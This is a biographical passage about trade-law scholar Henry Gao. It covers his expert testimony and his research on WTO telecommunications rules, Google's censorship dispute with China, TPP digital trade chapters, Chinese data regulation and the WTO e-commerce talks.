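Gao's think-tank work has left a fuller written record. He had long-standing ties to the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, before he became a senior fellow there. CIBEL also mentioned that fellowship when it welcomed him as a fellow in March 2023. In 2008, he presented a paper at a workshop on WTO reform that the Canadian centre sponsored. In it, he and Chin Leng Lim proposed that the WTO's dispute system should serve as a "common good" and also hear disputes under regional trade agreements. Governments have not adopted the idea, and the loss of the Appellate Body has made it harder to win support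 for it.

He has also written for an American audience. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group near Washington, published his *Rethinking China trade policy* in January 2021, the month Joe Biden became president, and his paper on China's regulatory crackdowns in 2022.

### Expert testimony

Singapore Management University's law school says that Gao has testified as an expert witness before the European Parliament and the US International Trade Commission (USITC), but gives no date or subject for either appearance. No record of the European hearing has been found, so the university is the only source for that claim. The university also lists him as an expert witness for the Hong Kong Police Force in 2005 but does not name the case.

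The American appearance is better documented. USITC's *Tentative Calendar of Public Hearing* (2017) lists Gao on the first panel in Washington on 4 April 2017, with seven minutes to speak. The calendar was a draft from the day before, so it shows only that he was due to appear, but together with the university's statement it leaves little doubt that he did. He was also on the programme of the American Society of International Law's annual meeting in Washington the following week.

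The commission is a federal agency whose work includes gathering facts on trade for the president and Congress. According to USITC's *Global Digital Trade I* (2017), the notice that opened the investigation, the hearing was for the first of three reports that the US Trade Representative had requested that January. This first report was to cover market opportunities in digital trade and the main foreign restrictions on it. USITC's *Digital Trade and the Impact of Barriers to Digital Trade* (2017), a news release, said the series was meant to find out how such barriers affected the competitiveness of American firms. No transcript of Gao's seven minutes has surfaced. He probably spoke about the digital rules of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, on which he had been giving papers since late 2015. The United States had withdrawn from that trade agreement ten weeks before the hearing.

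## How did Gao's work come to cover digital trade and data?

Gao came to digital trade through telecommunications law. After his consultancy in the WTO's Trade in Services Division, he wrote about who may use a telephone network in a foreign country. Google's quarrel with China in 2010 led him to ask what a government may block on such a network. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) then raised the question of what new treaties should require. Since 2019 he has written a good deal about data and why China treats it as a security issue.

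### Telephone networks

In 2008 Gao wrote three entries for a scholarly commentary on the GATS, including one on its Annex on Telecommunications. If a country has opened a sector such as banking to foreign companies, the annex lets those companies use its public telecom network on reasonable terms and send information across the border. Governments may still act to keep messages secure. WTO law has therefore had a rule on data flows since 1995, when few companies had a website. The other two entries cover the Fourth Protocol, which brought members' 1997 promises on basic telecommunications into force, and the Reference Paper, a set of rules to stop dominant operators from shutting out competitors. Gao covered all three texts again in a 2023 commentary.

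His 81-page article on the Mexican telecommunications case followed in 2009. The United States had complained that Telmex, Mexico's dominant operator, overcharged American companies for completing their calls, and in 2004 a WTO panel largely agreed. Mexico had argued that companies whose lines stopped at the border supplied no service across it. The panel disagreed, finding that a company can supply a service across a border without operating on the other side. By that reasoning, a search engine in California may be supplying a service to a user in Beijing, so Chinese filtering could be a trade barrier.

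### Google's case against China

In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack from China on its systems and would no longer censor its Chinese search results. It shut its China-based search engine that March, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL) and Taipei Times (2014). Taipei Times also reports that Google sent Chinese users to its servers in Hong Kong, which the Chinese government then blocked from time to time. Gao's 2021 chapter on Chinese data rules dates the exit to 2009, which must be a mistake.

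The US government considered a WTO complaint over Chinese internet censorship. In Singapore Management University's *Is there a WTO case against Chinese Internet censorship?* (2010), a question-and-answer piece that Reuters ran on 10 March, Gao commented on how China might respond. The university gave him S$24,631 that year to study the dispute. *Searching for the Missing Link* (2010), a conference paper by Gao, explained why the dispute was new. Earlier arguments about trade and human rights mostly concerned sanctions on countries accused of abuses. In this dispute, a government might use trade law to challenge the alleged abuse itself, because the censorship hurt foreign firms at least as much as Chinese ones. The claims would also fall under the GATS, whose negotiators probably did not foresee search engines.

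*Google's China problem* (2011) analyzes the case in the order a WTO panel would. A government owes some GATS duties only in the service sectors it has listed, so Gao began with China's list. It includes "value-added" telecommunications, which foreigners may supply through joint ventures with up to 50 percent foreign ownership. One entry, for online information and data processing, has a code that seems to match online content in the current United Nations product classification. But the GATS negotiators used an older version, in which the matching class covers only the network that carries the data, as Gao restated in *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics*. On this reading, China had at most opened Internet connection services, not the supply of information online. Its list also requires all international traffic to pass through gateways approved by the authorities, where filtering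 takes place.

Next came the duties. Gao examined three of them:

- National treatment protects foreign suppliers of services as it does imported goods.
- Most-favoured-nation treatment forbids it to favour one foreign country over another.
- The rules on domestic regulation require it to apply its measures reasonably and impartially.

Filtering is hard to challenge as discrimination if the same rules bind everyone, and Gao wrote in 2018 that foreign companies entering China face "the same restrictions" as local ones. A total block on a foreign site would be easier to challenge if its Chinese rival stayed open. Chinese users faced something close to that in June 2014, when the Los Angeles Times article *China broadens crackdown on Google services* reported that Gmail and many other Google services had been unavailable for two weeks.

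If China had broken a duty, it could still turn to the general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. Gao expected China to plead public order. But a measure is not "necessary" if the government could reach the same end with less harm to trade. China had just lost on this point in the dispute over publications and films, which involved its requirement that importing companies review content for the censors. The United States did not challenge censorship itself, and even proposed that the Chinese government do all the reviewing, which Gao found ironic. IP-Watch's *The Great Firewall of China* (2010) likewise noted that WTO rules do not forbid censorship as such.

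Gao tentatively concluded that Google did not have a strong case overall. The first step of his analysis is the easiest to dispute. China's list also includes "on-line information and database retrieval", which is a fair description of a search engine. In the publications dispute, the panel and the Appellate Body had read China's promise on "sound recording distribution" to include music sent over the Internet, over China's objection that online music was an entirely different service. A later panel could have read database retrieval just as broadly. The United States never filed the case, so no panel ruled on the question.

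### The TPP and "Digital or Trade?"

The Google study left Gao with rules that did not fit their subject. In *Can WTO law keep up with the Internet?*, he asked whether online activities count as goods or services. The answer decides how much a government owes, because national treatment covers all goods but only those services that a member has listed. Gao thought an e-book might count as a good, since the paper version does, but that most online activity looks more like a service. It is intangible, nobody can store it, and the user helps to produce it. (The university library dates the paper to 2017, but Gao himself cites it as 2014, which fits the volume number.)

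The TPP's drafters deliberately left this question open and wrote rules for "digital products" of either kind. According to Singapore Management University, Gao gave a talk on the American approach to digital trade in 2016 and found that nobody had compared it with China's, so he wrote a comparison. He presented *Digital or Trade?* in Buenos Aires during the WTO's ministerial conference of December 2017, and the Journal of International Economic Law published it the next year.

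Gao sorts the rules in the TPP chapter by the obligations they place on governments. The first group bars governments from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, discriminating against foreign digital products, restricting cross-border transfers of information, forcing companies to use local computers (data localisation) or demanding their source code. The second requires governments to give electronic signatures and documents legal force. The rest protect users from powerful companies, with rules on access to the Internet, consumer protection, personal information and spam. After the United States withdrew, the other 11 countries kept the chapter in the successor agreement they signed in March 2018.

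China had never signed anything like it. Its agreements with South Korea and Australia have e-commerce chapters, but they deal with matters such as electronic signatures and paperless customs forms, and neither side can enforce them through dispute settlement. In November 2016 China made its first e-commerce submission at the WTO. It ruled out new tariff cuts and sought only to clarify existing rules, which left little to discuss except faster customs procedures and more transparency. Gao found four differences between the two countries:

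| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What is traded | Digital content and services | Goods sold online, with payment and delivery services |
| Main barriers | Rules inside the border, such as limits on data flows | Tariffs and slow customs procedures |
| Who decides | Companies choose their own technology | Governments deal with governments |
| Relation to WTO rules | New rules | Better use of the old ones |

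He gave two reasons for the split. American Internet companies mostly sold search, social networking or content around the world, while Alibaba and JD.com sold physical goods. Each government also exported its own domestic rules. American law shielded websites from liability for what users posted and gave privacy little protection. China held websites responsible for their users' posts, and its restrictions kept Google and Facebook from competing with Baidu and Tencent.

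Gao's second reason, domestic rules, is stronger than his first. For the first, he relied on a Wikipedia list of the ten largest Internet companies, but the American companies on it include Amazon and eBay, which also trade mainly in physical goods. The second reason also explains why Baidu and Tencent, which sell services but served the Chinese market almost exclusively, did not push for free data flows.

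The article ends by recommending that WTO members start with what they already agree on, such as making the ban on customs duties permanent, and let governments choose their commitments on harder subjects or take on different levels of obligation. Gao later told the university that China might accept free data flows if an agreement gave it enough protection on national security. He cited the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 Asia-Pacific trade agreement in which China accepted rules on data flows and localisation. That agreement lets each government judge its own security needs, so China gave up less than the wording suggests.

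### Why China regulates data

"Digital or Trade?" treated China's domestic rules as one cause among others. Gao made them his main subject in an August 2019 working paper, *Data regulation with Chinese characteristics*, which became the 2021 chapter. The paper starts from the interests of companies, which want data to move freely, consumers, who want their personal data protected, and the state, which wants security while balancing the other two interests. In Gao's account, the United States puts companies first, the European Union puts privacy first and China puts security first.

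Gao says in the chapter that Chinese Internet regulation went through four stages, but he numbers only three. In the first, from 1987 to 1998, there were few rules and no lead agency. The second began in 1998, when a new Ministry of Information Industry took charge, but other agencies soon competed with it over online news, video and security. The third began in 2013, when a Communist Party decision made Internet governance a matter of national security. The next year, Xi Jinping became chair of a new leading group, whose office was in the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the Administration became the dominant regulator. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 may be the missing fourth stage, since Gao describes it as the culmination of the process.

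Gao argues that over the same period the object of regulation changed from hardware to software, then to content and finally to data. The hardware rule, from 1996, requires all international traffic to pass through official gateways. The software rules cover programs that bypass the gateways, and in 2017 a ministry expressly prohibited unauthorised virtual private networks. The content rules list forbidden material and require websites to remove and report it. Under a 2013 court interpretation, online defamation counts as serious once 5,000 people have viewed a post or 500 have forwarded it.

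The Cybersecurity Law added a requirement that operators of "critical information infrastructure" store personal information and important data inside China and undergo a security assessment before sending any abroad. The regulator's 2016 guide defined such infrastructure broadly, including any website with more than a million visitors a day and any platform with more than ten million registered users.

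The chapter's evidence fits this sequence only loosely. Gao says that the 1996 regulation already contained the hardware, software and content rules in outline, and that the list of forbidden content has hardly changed in 20 years. The changes were mostly in enforcement and detail. The storage rule was new, however, and his explanation is convincing. The Cyberspace Administration has no duty to help the industry grow, so it has little reason to consider the harm a restriction might do.

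### China at the e-commerce talks

Security also explains China's conduct in the Joint Statement Initiative, the e-commerce talks that 71 WTO members launched in December 2017 and that China joined in January 2019. Gao wrote a chapter on the subject, *Across the Great Wall* (2021).

In April 2019 China told the group that data flows, data storage and digital products needed "more exploratory discussions". Gao read this as a polite refusal to discuss them now. He also noticed that China wrote of the "trade-related aspects" of data flows, while the United States wrote of free flow. China could use that phrase to exclude services that users don't pay for. He gives the example of Google's search engine, where China could say that searches are not traded because nobody pays for them. This argument would give China another defence in a case like Google's, even if a panel found that China had opened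 the sector.

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for binding rules on data flows and localisation in these talks, so the text that the organisers published in July 2024 contains neither. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions among its parties and promotes electronic signatures and paperless trade, which is close to the modest start Gao had recommended in 2018. He assessed the talks in a 2024 essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, whose title asks whether the glass is "half empty or half full". The text is progress by the standard of his earlier article, but it changes very little for a company that wants to move data out of China.

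### Three kingdoms and a relaxation

Gao's 2023 chapter *Data sovereignty and trade agreements* is subtitled "Three digital kingdoms", probably a play on the period when three rival states divided China. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, lists a related work of his on "three data realms" and identifies them as the European Union, the United States and China. The work is about how to handle the risks when their rules differ. The 2021 chapter had already contrasted the three powers, describing each as favouring one of the three interests.

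Two of the three have since changed their positions. China's law indicating a need for government approval came in 2016, but DigiChina's *Moving Data, Moving Target* (2024) notes that regulators took until 2022 to finalise the assessment procedure. They then loosened it on 22 March 2024. Luo and Dan's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024) explains that the new provisions mainly exempt companies from procedures that the personal information law had imposed, such as the security assessment. A company may now send abroad the personal data it needs to book a customer's hotel, deliver a cross-border purchase, manage its staff or respond to an emergency. Most companies are also exempt if they export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year. Operators of critical infrastructure and exporters of "important data" still need an assessment.

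In *Bridging the Great Wall*, Zhang and Gao (2025) describe this as a change from putting security first to balancing it with economic development, and trace it to economic, political and international causes. Gao had not foreseen the change in 2021, when he expected Chinese data rules only to become more "sophisticated" and "omnipresent". With Sheng Zhang he also compares China's rules with recent American restrictions on sending data abroad. They find that the two countries' rules are becoming more alike in technique while the countries themselves grow further apart geopolitically. The 2018 picture of an America committed to free data flows is therefore out of date.

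### Funding, Singapore and artificial intelligence

The 2019 working paper appeared in the series of the university's Centre for AI and Data Governance, and Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the research. The paper is one of Gao's few links to artificial intelligence (AI). The others are two chapters in books on AI regulation. *Across the Great Wall* covers the e-commerce talks, and a 2022 chapter covers models of data regulation in trade agreements. Rules on data and source code affect companies that develop AI, which is presumably why the editors wanted these chapters. No title in Gao's list of publications mentions AI. The 2021 data chapter mentions it twice in passing, once to say that China was catching up with the United States and once as a reason why data matters more. The chapter takes no position on the risks of AI.

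Gao's largest listed grant came in 2022, when Garena Online, a Singapore games company, gave S$165,932 for a project he led on regulatory barriers to e-commerce in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. That is nearly as much as his six earlier university grants combined. Garena's parent company, Sea, also owns the shopping platform Shopee, which operates across the region and would gain from lower barriers. Gao's CV does not link any publication to the grant.

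He has also worked on digital rules for Singapore's government. Since 2021 he has belonged to a group on electronic bills of lading at Enterprise Singapore, the state trade promotion agency. A bill of lading is the document a shipping company issues for a cargo, and whoever holds the original can claim the goods. An electronic file has no obvious original, so the law must define what counts as holding it. The group studied methods that comply with a United Nations model law on this question. In the same year he joined a group on "IDC Policy Innovation" at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecommunications. Singapore Management University lists both memberships as current but does not say what either group has recommended.
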